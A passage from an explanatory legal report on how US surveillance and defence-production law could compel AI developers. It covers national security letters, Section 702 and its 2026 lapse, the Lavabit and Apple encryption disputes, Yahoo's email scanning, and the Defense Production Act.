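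The delay makes Anthropic's figure even less useful. The company cannot publish its 2025 total before the end of December 2026, so the public would learn of any letter received in January 2025 almost two years late, and only as part of a band. OpenAI's figures are more recent, but if it reported 0–249 for two consecutive half-years, its total for the year could be anywhere from 0 to 498.

The bands also hide trends. OpenAI's published band would not change if demands rose from 0 to 249. One more demand would move it to 250–499, which could look like a doubling. Switching formats would reveal little more about a company that receives few demands. If OpenAI chose bands of 500 to separate NSLs from FISA demands, it would probably report 0–499 three times.

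A company that reports a band has not necessarily received a demand. A company that had received none would be under no gag and could say so, but it might use the band from the start so that its wording does not have to change when the first letter arrives. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports are consistent with their having received demands or with their having received none.

### Twitter's attempt to publish more

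Until 2014 the government treated even the total number of demands a company received as classified. It began to let companies report the total in bands after Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked documents about US surveillance. In April 2014, Twitter sent the FBI a draft report on the second half of 2013. Twitter wanted to give exact numbers, including any zeros, or at least bands of 25 starting at 1. The FBI refused, though it would let Twitter say that only an "infinitesimally small percentage" of its users was affected, and Twitter sued.

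Jay Tabb, who led the FBI's national security branch, argued publicly that exact figures would give terrorists and other adversaries "a roadmap" to surveillance on Twitter. He said they could infer from a rise that investigators were paying more attention to the service, and from a zero that it was safe to use. He also argued that other companies would then demand the same freedom to publish, and an adversary could compare their figures and pick the least watched service.

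The district judge at first found the government's evidence insufficient, but ruled for the government after the FBI supplied more detailed classified statements. The Ninth Circuit agreed in March 2023. Judge Daniel Bress applied strict scrutiny and wrote that the decision depended mainly on the classified material. Twitter's lead lawyer had passed a background check for a security clearance, but the government would not let him read that material, saying he had no "need to know." Judge Lawrence VanDyke wrote separately that the unclassified statements were enough on their own. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

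The Ninth Circuit also disagreed with *Doe v. Mukasey*. Bress reasoned that a company under an NSL gag is withholding something it learned only from the government, much like a grand jury witness who hears another person's testimony, so he saw no need for the *Freedman* safeguards. This makes little difference to a gag on a single letter, since the 2015 law already lets a company make the government go to court. There is no such procedure for aggregate figures, so a company that wants to publish more than the bands allow has to bring the lawsuit itself, as Twitter did in a case that took more than eight years.

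Civil liberties groups object that the government is censoring a company's truthful account of its own dealings with the state. EFF called the ruling "a new low in judicial deference". The ACLU (American Civil Liberties Union) and EFF had argued that the restriction was a prior restraint (a ban on speech before it takes place) and that the government should have to meet an even stricter test than the court used. They can also point out that Twitter's figures were nine years old when the court ruled, so any suspect the figures might have alerted had already had a long time to change services.

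Tabb's argument is stronger for small or new services than for large ones. A spy who uses ChatGPT presumably assumes that OpenAI receives some secret demands, and would learn little from a total of 12 or 40. On a new service with few users, a suspect could infer from a change from zero to one that the FBI had found him. Congress seems to have had this in mind when it required companies that report in bands of 500 or 1,000 to wait 540 days before counting the first FISA demand for a new product. The government's case for exact secrecy about a service with hundreds of millions of users depends largely on evidence that the public cannot see.

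### Warrant canaries

Some companies have tried to reveal secret demands with a "warrant canary", a regular statement that the company has never received a certain kind of order. If one arrives, the company stops making the statement, and readers can infer why. The name comes from the canaries that miners used to detect poisonous gas. Apple's first transparency report, in 2013, said that it had never received an order for business records under the PATRIOT Act. Reddit made a similar statement about national security demands in its report for 2014 and left it out the following year.

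The legal theory depends on the difference between forbidding speech and forcing it. Courts sometimes let the government order a company to keep a secret, but the Supreme Court has been much more hostile to laws that make people express something they do not believe. In 1943 it held that a state could not force schoolchildren to salute the flag. If the government ordered a company to keep its canary in place after a letter arrived, it would be forcing the company to lie to its customers.

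No US court is known to have ruled on this theory. Its obvious weakness is that section 2709 forbids a recipient to disclose the demand "to any person", and a judge could decide that a company does so when it removes a statement that it set up for that purpose. *Twitter v. Garland* makes such a ruling more likely. The Ninth Circuit let the government keep Twitter from publishing whether it had received a particular kind of demand at all, which was one of the facts that Tabb said would help an adversary. A company that removed its canary would reveal the same fact.

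Even a lawful canary is hard to interpret. A company might drop the statement because a new lawyer was nervous or someone rewrote the page. When users asked Reddit's chief executive about the missing passage, he said he had been advised not to say anything either way. EFF and several partners ran a website that tracked canaries, but closed it in 2016, partly because they could rarely tell what a change meant. A canary also works only once for each kind of order, and it doesn't indicate whose account the government asked about.

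## What does Section 702 require of US providers?

Section 702 of FISA requires American communications and computing companies to help the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad. A national security letter can give the FBI a foreigner's name, while Section 702 can give the government that person's conversations without a judge approving them as a target. Congress let the law lapse on 12 June 2026, but companies must still obey directives issued before then.

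### From certification to search

The attorney general and the director of national intelligence start by signing a certification, which lists the kinds of foreign intelligence that agencies may collect for up to a year but doesn't name targets. According to ODNI, the FISA Court has approved four subjects: foreign governments, terrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, the drug trade. The certification comes with three sets of rules, which cover how agencies choose targets, protect Americans' information and search what they have collected.

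The FISA Court then checks the package against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and considers how well the agencies have followed their earlier rules. In February 2025 it rejected the first version of the drug certification because the rules did not spell out the stricter test that FISA applies to information about Americans. The agencies rewrote the rules and the court approved them in April. The court reviews the method for choosing targets but doesn't approve each target. In 2025 it issued three certification orders, including the refusal, while the agencies had almost 350,000 targets.

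Once the court approves, the two officials can send a directive to any company that meets the law's definition of a provider. The company must immediately supply the "information, facilities, or assistance" needed for the collection and keep the collection secret. The government pays for the work, and the law protects the company from lawsuits over it. One directive can cover many targets.

The targets come through the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US agency for electronic spying. Before its analysts "task" a selector, such as an email address or phone number, they must write down why the person using it appears to be a foreigner abroad who is likely to have, receive or send intelligence that a certification covers. Three trained analysts review each proposal and the Justice Department later checks the record, according to the government's booklet *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence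 Surveillance Act*.

Foreign intelligence includes information about a foreign power that relates to US security or foreign affairs, so the man in Nairobi might qualify as a target because he works in a trade ministry or writes to someone who does. He need not be a spy or a criminal. The email address he used to register with the chatbot could serve as the selector.

The encyclopedia article *FBI Section 702 query violations* lists two ways the government collects the data, PRISM and upstream collection. Under PRISM, the government sends the selector to a company that serves the target, and the company sends back the target's communications. The programme became public in June 2013, when newspapers published slides leaked by Snowden. One slide described collection "directly from the servers" of nine companies, including Microsoft, Google and Apple. The companies denied giving the government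 direct access, and a federal privacy board later described a process much closer to their account. In upstream collection, the companies that run the internet's main cables help to pick out the traffic. This would reveal little of a chatbot conversation, because the connection between the user and the service is normally encrypted. PRISM would be more useful, since the developer can usually read the chats on its own machines.

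No AI developer is publicly known to have received a Section 702 directive. The upper limit of OpenAI's reporting band for late 2025 is 249 accounts, less than 0.1% of the year's Section 702 targets, so OpenAI itself could have supplied only a tiny part of the collection.

Agencies may collect only what a target sends or receives. The NSA used to collect some messages that only mentioned a target's email address or phone number. Congress banned this "abouts" collection without exception in 2024, as the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains. So an agency could not use Section 702 to find every chatbot user who had typed the Nairobi man's email address into a prompt.

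Finally, analysts search the stored data. The FBI, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center each receive part of it, and the FBI's part covered about 3% of targets in 2025. A search must be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence, but it needs no warrant, even if the analyst is looking for an American who wrote to a target. The table gives ODNI's official figures.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
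|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 targets | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
| Search terms for Americans: NSA, CIA and counterterrorism centre | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| Search terms for Americans: FBI (years ending in November) | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |

The number of targets rose by 30% in two years. This count may be higher than the number of people targeted, because the agencies count each selector as a separate target until they learn that two belong to the same user. The FBI's searches fell by about 90% in 2024, the year Congress began requiring FBI staff to get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching for an American. The same law banned most FBI searches that look only for evidence of a crime.

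These searches are the main reason the law is controversial. The agencies say they have found no reliable way to estimate how many Americans' messages they hold. A target's chatbot conversations may contain fewer of these messages than his email does, since he is writing to a machine rather than another person. But Americans would still appear in whatever he pasted in, such as a letter he wanted translated.

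In 2024 the House of Representatives rejected a warrant requirement on a tied vote. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants the law reformed, argued in an interview published by BTPM (2026) that such a requirement would not reduce the programme's value, because officials could get a warrant or use one of the exceptions. Supporters of the present system point to how much the agencies rely on it. According to the government's booklet, 24% of the NSA's intelligence reports in 2025 contained Section 702 information.

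### What it costs to refuse

The people under surveillance seldom get a chance to object, which leaves the companies to do so. Prosecutors must notify a defendant before using Section 702 material in a criminal case, but they gave no such notice in 2023, 2024 or 2025.

A company can ask the FISA Court to change or cancel a directive. A judge can dismiss a frivolous challenge within days and normally has 30 days to decide a serious one. The loser can appeal to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, a panel of three judges, and then to the Supreme Court. If a company refuses to comply, the government can ask the FISA Court to order it to. A company that disobeys the order is in contempt, and the court can fine it.

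In 2007 Yahoo refused to comply with directives issued under the Protect America Act, a temporary law that Congress replaced with Section 702 the following year. Yahoo argued that the Fourth Amendment required a warrant and that the law left too much to officials' discretion. In April 2008 the FISA Court ordered Yahoo to comply and would not suspend the order while the company appealed. The government then asked for fines of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, and Yahoo began to comply in May. Four weeks of refusal would have cost the company about $26 million, and eight weeks about $446 million.

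Yahoo lost its appeal in August. The Court of Review accepted that a company could invoke its customers' constitutional rights, but held that the government needs no warrant to collect foreign intelligence from foreign powers or their agents abroad. It found the surveillance reasonable because of the safeguards officials had promised. The court published its opinion in 2009 without Yahoo's name. Other companies could not read about the fines until the government released most of the case file more than five years later, in 2014.

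An AI developer that made the same constitutional argument today would probably lose too. It might do better with a narrower claim, such as that the government had targeted someone in the United States or that the law doesn't cover its kind of business.

### Which companies count as providers

The second of those arguments has worked once. Until 2024, an "electronic communication service provider" could be any of five things:

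- a telecommunications carrier;
- a service that lets users send or receive communications;
- a remote computing service, which stores or processes data for the public;
- any other communication provider with access to communications as they travel or while they are stored;
- an officer, employee or agent of any of these.

In 2022 a company challenged a Section 702 directive, arguing that it was not an "electronic communication service provider" as the law defined the term. The FISA Court agreed, as did the Court of Review in 2023. The published opinions are heavily redacted and omit the company's name and business, but The New York Times later reported that it was a data centre for cloud computing. The Court of Review noted that Congress could change the law if the ruling exposed an unintended gap.

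In April 2024, Congress expanded Section 702's definition of a provider to include any "other service provider" with access to equipment that is or may be used to transmit or store communications. A provider no longer has to be in the communications business or have access to the messages themselves. Congress exempted businesses that are mainly hotels or similar lodging, homes, community facilities, or places that serve food. It also added "custodian" to the list of people who count as providers.

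Critics called this the "make everyone a spy" provision, because almost every business has a router, a server or a phone system, and cleaners, landlords and repair firms have access to other companies' equipment. The exemptions strengthen the critics' reading, since Congress would not have needed to exempt cafés from a definition that covered only data centres. Critics also worry that a landlord, which can't pull out one person's messages as an email company can, might have to let the NSA connect the agency's own devices to equipment that carries everyone's messages.

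The Justice Department told Congress in 2024 that it would apply the new wording only to the type of company involved in the court case. That promise is not in the statute, so a later administration could drop it. Because directives are secret, the public can't check whether the department has kept its word. Supporters wanted the text to stay vague because naming the type of business would tell foreign targets which services to avoid. However broad the definition is, the government may still target only foreigners abroad. Senator Mark Warner, then chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, said he would get the wording narrowed, but Congress had not narrowed it when the law lapsed two years later.

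A developer that runs a chatbot probably met even the old definition. The second and third categories in Section 702 come from the laws that govern ordinary police access to communications, and a chatbot plausibly fits either. A company that trains on its users' chats might fall outside the Stored Communications Act's content rules, but the definition of a remote computing service has no exception for training. Its users' chats could therefore lose the Act's protection while the company still has to obey a Section 702 directive.

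Large cloud companies are remote computing services under both versions, because they sell storage and processing to the public. If a developer runs its chatbot on rented machines, the government could serve the host without involving the developer. The host must keep the collection secret, so the developer might never know there was a demand to challenge. The demand would also be missing from the developer's transparency report. How much the host could deliver would depend on whether it could read the data on those machines.

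The old definition may not have covered a data centre that supplies only a building, power and cooling, and the company that won in 2022 may have been this kind of provider. The new definition clearly covers such a data centre because its staff can reach the servers. On its face, it also covers a firm whose engineers maintain a developer's chips, because they can reach the servers too. The government's promise might exclude the maintenance firm but would presumably not exclude the data centre.

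A developer that only publishes model weights for others to download is the most likely to fall outside Section 702. It runs no service through which users communicate, so it probably did not meet the old definition of a provider. It may meet the new one, since it presumably has servers, but it would have no chats to hand over.

### Could a directive reach model weights?

Model weights can legally count as a communication, because federal law defines an electronic communication as almost any transfer of signs, signals or data. That would include a developer copying a weight file from one data centre to another.

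The limits on targeting are a much bigger obstacle. The government may target only foreigners outside the United States, and an American corporation is legally a "U.S. person". Nor may it target a foreigner as a pretext for collecting from an American. If the NSA tasked the Nairobi man's email address, it could get his prompts and the model's answers, but the weights that produced those answers are not his communications. Goitein told a Senate committee in *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* (2026) that the law lets the government obtain foreigners' "communications and other personal information", a description that does not fit a commercial model.

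For an American developer, Section 702 puts foreign users' chats at far more risk than the model. A foreign developer's weights are more exposed. If a company in another country trains a model on rented American machines and stores the files on them, the company is a foreign target, the files are its own data, and the American host is a provider. If the government could show that it expected to get foreign intelligence covered by a certification, it might be able to make the host hand over the model. There is no public record that it has done this.

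### The law has lapsed but the directives continue

Congress has always given Section 702 an expiry date. It postponed the latest one from 20 April 2026 to 12 June, when all of Title VII of FISA, which contains Section 702, was repealed automatically.

Collection continued because an earlier law keeps any existing "order, authorization, or directive" in effect until it expires. Lawmakers and their aides have said that the FISA Court approved the latest certifications in March 2026 for one year. Collection can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Goitein also told BTPM the day before the repeal that the end date was March 2027.

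Some commentators expected companies to resist once the law was gone. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that this would be risky because the protection from lawsuits still applies to existing directives and the FISA Court can still hold a company in contempt. Yahoo's case is a precedent. The Protect America Act expired in February 2008, while the case was pending, and the FISA Court ruled that similar wording preserved both the directives and its power to enforce them. The Court of Review upheld the order against Yahoo without discussing that point.

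It is less certain whether the government could now serve a directive on a company that had none in June. The government could argue that the yearly authorisation is still in force and still allows new directives. The company could reply that a clause preserving existing directives does not permit new ones. This matters more for a young AI company than for Google or Microsoft, which have dealt with such demands for years.

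Congress had not restored the law by 25 November 2026. That day, the privacy group EPIC described the March court order as the only legal document allowing the programme to continue. EPIC had sued the day before to obtain the court's opinion, which it says describes "major compliance problems". In April, the two leaders of the Senate intelligence committee had asked for the opinion to be published within 15 days.

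The dispute is now partly about timing. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and the new members are more likely to demand a warrant for searches about Americans. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, has described a plan to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before they take office. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wants to act before then, because he expects "a very different 702" from the new Congress. Senator Ron Wyden, who has opposed the programme for years, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

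One bill from earlier in 2026 would have extended Section 702 unchanged, including the 2024 definition of a provider. Another would have narrowed the definition and required a warrant for searches about Americans. Two Republican committee chairmen have asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. An order could set what agencies collect, but it could not by itself give companies the protection from lawsuits that Congress wrote into Section 702.

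### What would be left in March 2027

If Congress does nothing, the government will generally have to go back to getting a FISA Court order for each target. Under Title I of FISA, which covers electronic surveillance, an official must swear to facts showing probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using, or about to use, the account in question. A judge hears the government's case without the target present. The order can still require a company to help.

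If the man in Nairobi spies for a foreign state, the government could probably get an order for his chats. If he is just well informed about his ministry's trade policy, the government may well have no grounds for an order, though he could have been a Section 702 target.

Individual orders covered an estimated 606 people and groups in 2025, 49 of them American, according to ODNI. Section 702 had 577 times as many targets. If each of those targets required an individual order, the lawyers and judges who now handle hundreds of cases a year could not take on hundreds of thousands, so agencies would have to drop most of their targets or find another way to collect from them.

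In January 2025 the court also refused an FBI application to use a classified surveillance technique, because the government had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the places it wanted to monitor. An application to monitor an AI company's shared servers might fail for the same reason, since most of the people using them would have no connection to the case.

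FISA once contained a power that would have suited models better than Section 702 does. The USA PATRIOT Act's version of FISA's business records section let the FBI ask the FISA Court to order a company to produce "any tangible thing" relevant to a national security investigation. This covered documents, records and other items, and the government might have argued that it included a drive holding source code or weights. The government would still have had to explain how the code or weights were relevant to an investigation into terrorism, spying or other foreign intelligence matters.

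That version expired on 15 March 2020, except for investigations that began before then or that concern offences that began or took place before then. The court issued three such orders in 2025. In other investigations, the FBI can seek records only from transport companies, lodging businesses, physical storage businesses and vehicle rental firms, and must give specific facts suggesting that the person the records concern is a foreign power or its agent. An AI developer is none of these businesses. A data centre that rents out floor space might conceivably count as physical storage, but an order would cover its own records about a suspected foreign agent, not the files on its tenants' machines.

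## Can a US company be made to surrender its keys or write new software?

In 2013 a federal judge forced an American email company to hand over the keys that protected all its customers' traffic so that the FBI could monitor a single customer. In 2016 another judge ordered Apple to write software that would defeat an iPhone's security. No appeals court has decided whether either order was lawful, so an AI developer that received a similar demand would have only partial precedents to cite.

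### Six weeks at Lavabit

Ladar Levison owned and ran Lavabit, a small email service with more than 400,000 users. Judge Steven Agee recounts the dispute in his appeal ruling, *In re Under Seal* (Agee, 2014). The court kept the FBI target's name secret, but The Register (2013) and other outlets identified him as Edward Snowden.

On 28 June 2013 a magistrate judge authorised the FBI to install a "pen/trap" device on Lavabit's system. The device records who writes to whom and when, but not what they write, and is easier to get approved than a wiretap. Levison told FBI agents that day that he would not help, because the customer had turned on Lavabit's encryption and he did not want to defeat his own system. The government immediately obtained a second order, which required unencrypted data under threat of criminal contempt.

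For the next eleven days Levison ignored the FBI's requests to talk. On 9 July the district court ordered him to explain why it should not hold him in contempt. On 13 July he offered to collect the customer's connection data himself for $2,000 and deliver it when the 60-day order ended, or daily for another $1,500. The government turned him down because it wanted the data in real time and would not be able to check the accuracy of what he sent.

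On 16 July the government obtained a warrant for Lavabit's private keys. At a hearing that day Levison, who had no lawyer with him, agreed to the device's installation but not to giving up the keys. The FBI then installed the device but could not pick out the customer's data from the encrypted traffic.

Lavabit, which had a lawyer again by then, asked Judge Claude Hilton to cancel the warrant. Hilton refused on 1 August and gave Levison until 5pm the next day to comply. According to HuffPost, a prosecutor had assured the court that no agents would look through the other 400,000 customers' information. Levison told *The New York Times* that "you don't need to bug an entire city to bug one guy's phone calls".

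On 2 August Levison gave the FBI the keys as an 11-page printout in 4-point type, most of it illegible. Prosecutors complained that agents would have to type in 2,560 characters and that one wrong keystroke would make the system useless, according to WAMC (2013). Three days later the judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day, starting on 6 August. Levison supplied usable keys and shut the service down on 7 August, and announced the closure the next day (The Next Web, 2013). The FBI had lost six weeks of data. Two days of fines would have cost Lavabit $10,000, far less than the government had sought from Yahoo in 2008.

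### Why one key exposed everyone

Lavabit had only five key pairs, one for each mail protocol it supported, and used them for all its customers. Each pair had a public key, which anyone could use to encrypt a message, and a private key that decrypted it.

In the older way of setting up a secure connection, the customer's device generated a random secret, encrypted it with the company's public key and sent it. The company decrypted the secret with its private key, and both sides used it to compute the temporary "session keys" that encrypted everything else. An eavesdropper who had recorded the exchange and later obtained the private key could recover the secret, compute the session keys and read the whole conversation. The same private key worked on recordings of every customer's traffic, old and new, and exposed passwords as well as emails.

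Forward secrecy prevents this by creating fresh keys for every session without sending a secret. The two sides publicly agree on two numbers, *g* and *p*. The device picks a private random number *a*, raises *g* to the power *a*, divides the result by *p* and sends the remainder. The server does the same with its own private number, *b*. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own private number, divides by *p* and takes the remainder. Both get the same answer because (*g*^*a*)^*b* equals (*g*^*b*)^*a*. If *g* is 5, *p* is 23, *a* is 6 and *b* is 15, the device sends 8, the server sends 19, and both arrive at 2. With numbers hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper who sees both messages has no practical way to find the answer.

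TLS 1.3, the current standard for secure web connections, uses forward secrecy for ordinary sessions, so someone who seizes a company's long-term key cannot use it to read recordings of earlier sessions. That key only signs the server's message to prove that it came from the real server. The encryption depends on private numbers that both sides delete afterwards.

A government with the long-term key could still intercept a user's connection and pose as the server. It could read only the new conversations it intercepted this way, and it would run some risk of discovery. Forward secrecy also does not hide chats from the chatbot developer, which can usually read what it receives. An agency would therefore need the developer's traffic keys mainly if the developer refused to cooperate or if the agency wanted to collect chats without further help.

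### What the appeals court left open

In April 2014 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, upheld the contempt finding. The pen/trap law requires a company to give "all information, facilities, and technical assistance" needed to install the device. Lavabit argued on appeal that this required it to help attach the device, but not to hand over keys that would make the device's output readable. The law's clause on outgoing messages refers only to "installation", while the clause on incoming messages also covers "operation". In its brief, published by Justia, Lavabit also argued that the Fourth Amendment forbade the seizure.

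The judges did not rule on any of this. Levison's only objection to the pen/trap order in the lower court had been one sentence about compromising his network, so they held that he had forfeited the argument about the statute. An appeals court can sometimes consider a forfeited argument if the lower court made a plain error, but Lavabit had not argued that it did. The judges did not consider the warrant either, because disobeying the pen/trap order was enough to justify the contempt finding.

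The ruling is therefore weak authority for seizing a company's keys. It does show that a company must raise specific legal objections from the first hearing, which is hard for a small firm under a gag order.

### Ordering Apple to unlock phones

Lavabit already had the keys the government wanted, whereas in the iPhone cases the government wanted Apple to do work for it. The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate" to carry out their other powers and "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court held that a judge could use the Act to make a phone company help the FBI install a pen register, which records the numbers a person dials. Judges applying that case consider how closely the company is connected to the matter, how heavy a burden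 the order would impose, and whether the government needs the company's help.

In Brooklyn, drug agents had a warrant to search the iPhone of Jun Feng, a methamphetamine suspect. The phone ran an older operating system, so Apple could bypass its passcode, as it had done for the government at least 70 times before. Magistrate Judge James Orenstein asked for Apple's views before ruling on whether to order it to help, and Apple objected. Feng pleaded guilty, but the government still wanted the order.

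Magistrate Judge Orenstein refused the government's request for an order requiring Apple's help on 29 February 2016 in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc.* (Orenstein, 2016). He reasoned that Congress had considered giving the government this kind of power but had not done so, and that a judge could not use the All Writs Act to grant it. On the day prosecutors filed their request, the FBI's director had told a Senate committee that the administration was not seeking legislation. The government renewed its request, but the case closed later that year without an appeals court ruling. A magistrate judge's decision does not bind other judges.

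The California case began after a terrorist attack in San Bernardino that killed 14 people. The FBI had the work phone of one attacker, Syed Rizwan Farook, but too many wrong passcodes might erase its contents. On 16 February 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym signed an *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2016). It required Apple to turn off the automatic erasure, let the FBI enter passcodes electronically, and remove any delay the software added between guesses. The order proposed that Apple do this by writing a file that would run only on Farook's phone and signing it as genuine. Apple estimated that this would take six to ten employees two to four weeks.

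Apple asked the court to cancel the order. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay because an "outside party" might be able to open the phone. A week later it said it had opened the phone, and on 29 March Pym cancelled the order, according to Choi (2017). No court ruled on Apple's objections.

### How the tests divided the two sides

On closeness, Orenstein pointed out that the phone company in 1977 was a regulated utility that owned the lines the suspects were using. Apple had sold Feng his phone and had nothing to do with his crimes. Prosecutors in California replied that Apple stays connected to every iPhone because the phones run only software that Apple has signed.

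The two sides also measured the burden differently. In *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (U.S. Attorney for the Central District of California, 2016), the government measured it in staff time, which it offered to pay for. It cited a 1980 Ninth Circuit ruling that made the phone company Mountain Bell program twelve computers to trace calls. That precedent applies to AI companies in San Francisco, so it is hard for them to argue that writing code is always too much to ask. But Mountain Bell did not have to break a security feature it had sold to its customers.

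Orenstein thought that a company's promises to its customers and the dozen similar cases then pending also mattered. When he asked whether the government's reasoning would let a judge force a drug company to supply chemicals for executions despite the company's moral objections, prosecutors would not say.

The weakest part of the government's case was its claim that it needed Apple's help. In an unrelated case in Brooklyn, prosecutors had said that federal agents had a tool for unlocking iPhones, and Orenstein found their statements too contradictory to rely on. On 10 March the U.S. Attorney wrote that "Apple alone" could remove the barriers on Farook's phone, but by 28 March the FBI had opened it without Apple.

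Apple also argued that code is speech, so an order to write it violates the First Amendment. The government answered that the code would be functional and express no opinion, that nobody outside Apple would see it, and that the law often compels speech, such as witness testimony. The Supreme Court has since held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, though Rozenshtein notes that several justices doubted how broadly this applies. The First Amendment argument would be stronger against forced retraining of a model, which could change the values expressed in its answers.

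### The scanner at Yahoo

In 2015, Yahoo secretly searched its customers' incoming email for the US government. Reuters' *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions of Its Mail Users* (2016) described a custom program that checked every message for a set of characters that intelligence officials had supplied, and stored any matches for them to collect. Yahoo's chief executive, Marissa Mayer, and its general counsel had gone directly to the email engineers. The security team found the program in May 2015 and at first thought hackers had broken in. Alex Stamos, the head of security, resigned and told his staff that a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored emails.

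Officials gave *The New York Times* a milder account. According to passages quoted by emptywheel (2016), a national security blog, a judge had found probable cause to believe that only a foreign terrorist organisation used the "signature" in question. Yahoo had adapted its existing scanning systems. Stanford Law School's summary describes these as filters for spam and child pornography, and attributes the order to the FISA Court.

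The two accounts disagree on whether the government made Yahoo build a new tool or adjust an existing one, and that difference could decide whether a court finds the burden reasonable. Yahoo called the first report "misleading" but did not explain what it had done. Google and Microsoft denied doing anything similar, CBS News reported. The scanning has since stopped, and the order apparently predates the June 2015 law that requires the government to publish significant FISA Court rulings (ABA Journal), so the judge's reasoning may never become public.

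Reuters' *Yahoo Email Scanning For U.S. Spy Agency Shows Push to Recast Privacy* (2016) described the government's broader legal theory that an automatic search of everyone's messages does no unreasonable harm until a person looks at the results. Robert Litt, then the top lawyer for the director of national intelligence, compared such scanning to a virus check. The law professor Orin Kerr said much of this was "unrecognizable" as Fourth Amendment law. Some Yahoo employees thought the company could have won a legal challenge, but Mayer and other executives expected to lose.

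AI developers also run automatic checks on chats to catch misuse. If a court accepted the officials' account of the Yahoo order, the government could argue that searching for one more phrase is a minor change. The 2024 ban on "abouts" collection might not prevent this, because it applies to Section 702 and officials described the Yahoo order as an individual one.

### Making a developer log one user's chats

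Suppose a man in Nairobi is a suspect in a US fraud case and uses a chatbot whose developer deletes every conversation as soon as it ends. A search warrant would produce no old chats. To get his future chats, prosecutors would probably apply for a wiretap order and ask the judge to make the developer record them.

The government might not need the All Writs Act, because the wiretap law has its own assistance clause, worded much like the one in the Lavabit case. It requires help that causes "a minimum of interference" with the customer's service. In 2003 the Ninth Circuit relied on that limit to reject an order requiring a company to eavesdrop through a car's built-in phone system, because the car's emergency service could not work properly during the surveillance. This objection would probably fail for a chatbot, which can answer normally while the developer saves a copy of the conversation.

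If the judge turned to the All Writs Act, the developer would find it harder than Apple did to argue that it was too far removed from the case, because the suspect would be typing into the developer's own service. The burden would also be small if engineers could switch on logging for one account. Levison priced a similar job, for connection data only, at $2,000. The developer could argue that it had promised customers to keep nothing. Orenstein would have given that weight, but other courts have rejected arguments based on customer trust. A judge might find the order unnecessary if agents could get the same chats from the suspect's phone, although seizing it would alert him.

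The free speech argument looks weak against an order to keep a log that only investigators will read. It would be stronger if the government also made the developer continue telling the customer that it saved nothing, because the developer would then be forced to lie. Companies object to maintaining a false warrant canary for the same reason.

A court would probably order the logging if the developer can read chats as it processes them. If the developer had designed its system so that its staff could not read them, the government would have to ask for a redesign, and the case would be much more like Apple's.

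### A demand for the signing key

A demand for a developer's software-signing key would threaten far more people than an order to log one account. An agency with the key could sign an altered version of the developer's desktop app or coding agent and send it in place of the real update to any user whose traffic it could intercept. Some of these programs can read and change the user's files, so the agency could obtain much more than chats. Forward secrecy would not prevent this, because the altered program would run on the user's machine.

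Signing one file for the government is much less dangerous than surrendering the signing key. A signature is a number calculated from the file and the private key. Anyone can check it with the public key, but no one can use it to recover the private key or sign something else. If Apple had signed a file that worked only on Farook's phone, changing the phone's identifier in the file would have made the signature invalid. The U.S. Attorney relied on this to argue that other iPhones would be safe, and described Apple's source code and signing key as "the keys to the kingdom".

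In a footnote, the same brief raised the possibility of taking both the source code and Apple's signing key. The government said it had not demanded them because it thought Apple would like that even less, but it added that handing them over might save Apple's programmers some work. It cited the Lavabit appeal, although the court in that case had never decided whether a company must give up its keys. According to Fortune (2016), it was unclear whether a demand for the source code would succeed.

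The developer's best defence would be that the government does not need the key if the developer can sign a single file itself, but the developer would have to be willing to sign it. Levison's offer to collect one customer's data came two weeks late and did not include real-time delivery. Three days later, the government sought the keys to everyone's traffic.

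## Can the US government compel an AI developer to hand over or change a model?

The US government can almost certainly require an AI company to give it priority over other customers for a model the company already sells. Forcing the company to drop its conditions of use would be harder, and forcing it to retrain the model or hand over the weights would be harder still. The main law is the Defense Production Act (DPA). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, but when the company refused his terms, he excluded its products from military systems instead. The courts have therefore ruled on the exclusion but not on the Act.

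### Three powers in one Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally had seven parts, called titles. Congress let four lapse in 1953, including the one that let the government requisition property, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Three of the remaining powers could affect an AI developer.

Under the priorities power, an agency can mark an order as "rated", and the supplier must fill it before its other orders. The supplier must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so a rated order for a chatbot service could give the developer priority in renting computers. Rozenshtein calls this power well established, and agencies use it regularly, including for software.

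The same section of the Act also lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of contracts by anyone he finds capable of performing them. He can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, found that the government has barely used the allocation power since, although Presidents Trump and Biden both redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

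The third power lets the president demand information from "any person" if he considers it necessary to administer the Defense Production Act, according to *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Biden used this power in an October 2023 executive order that required developers of the largest models to report on their training runs, safety tests, and who held the model weights and how they protected them. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

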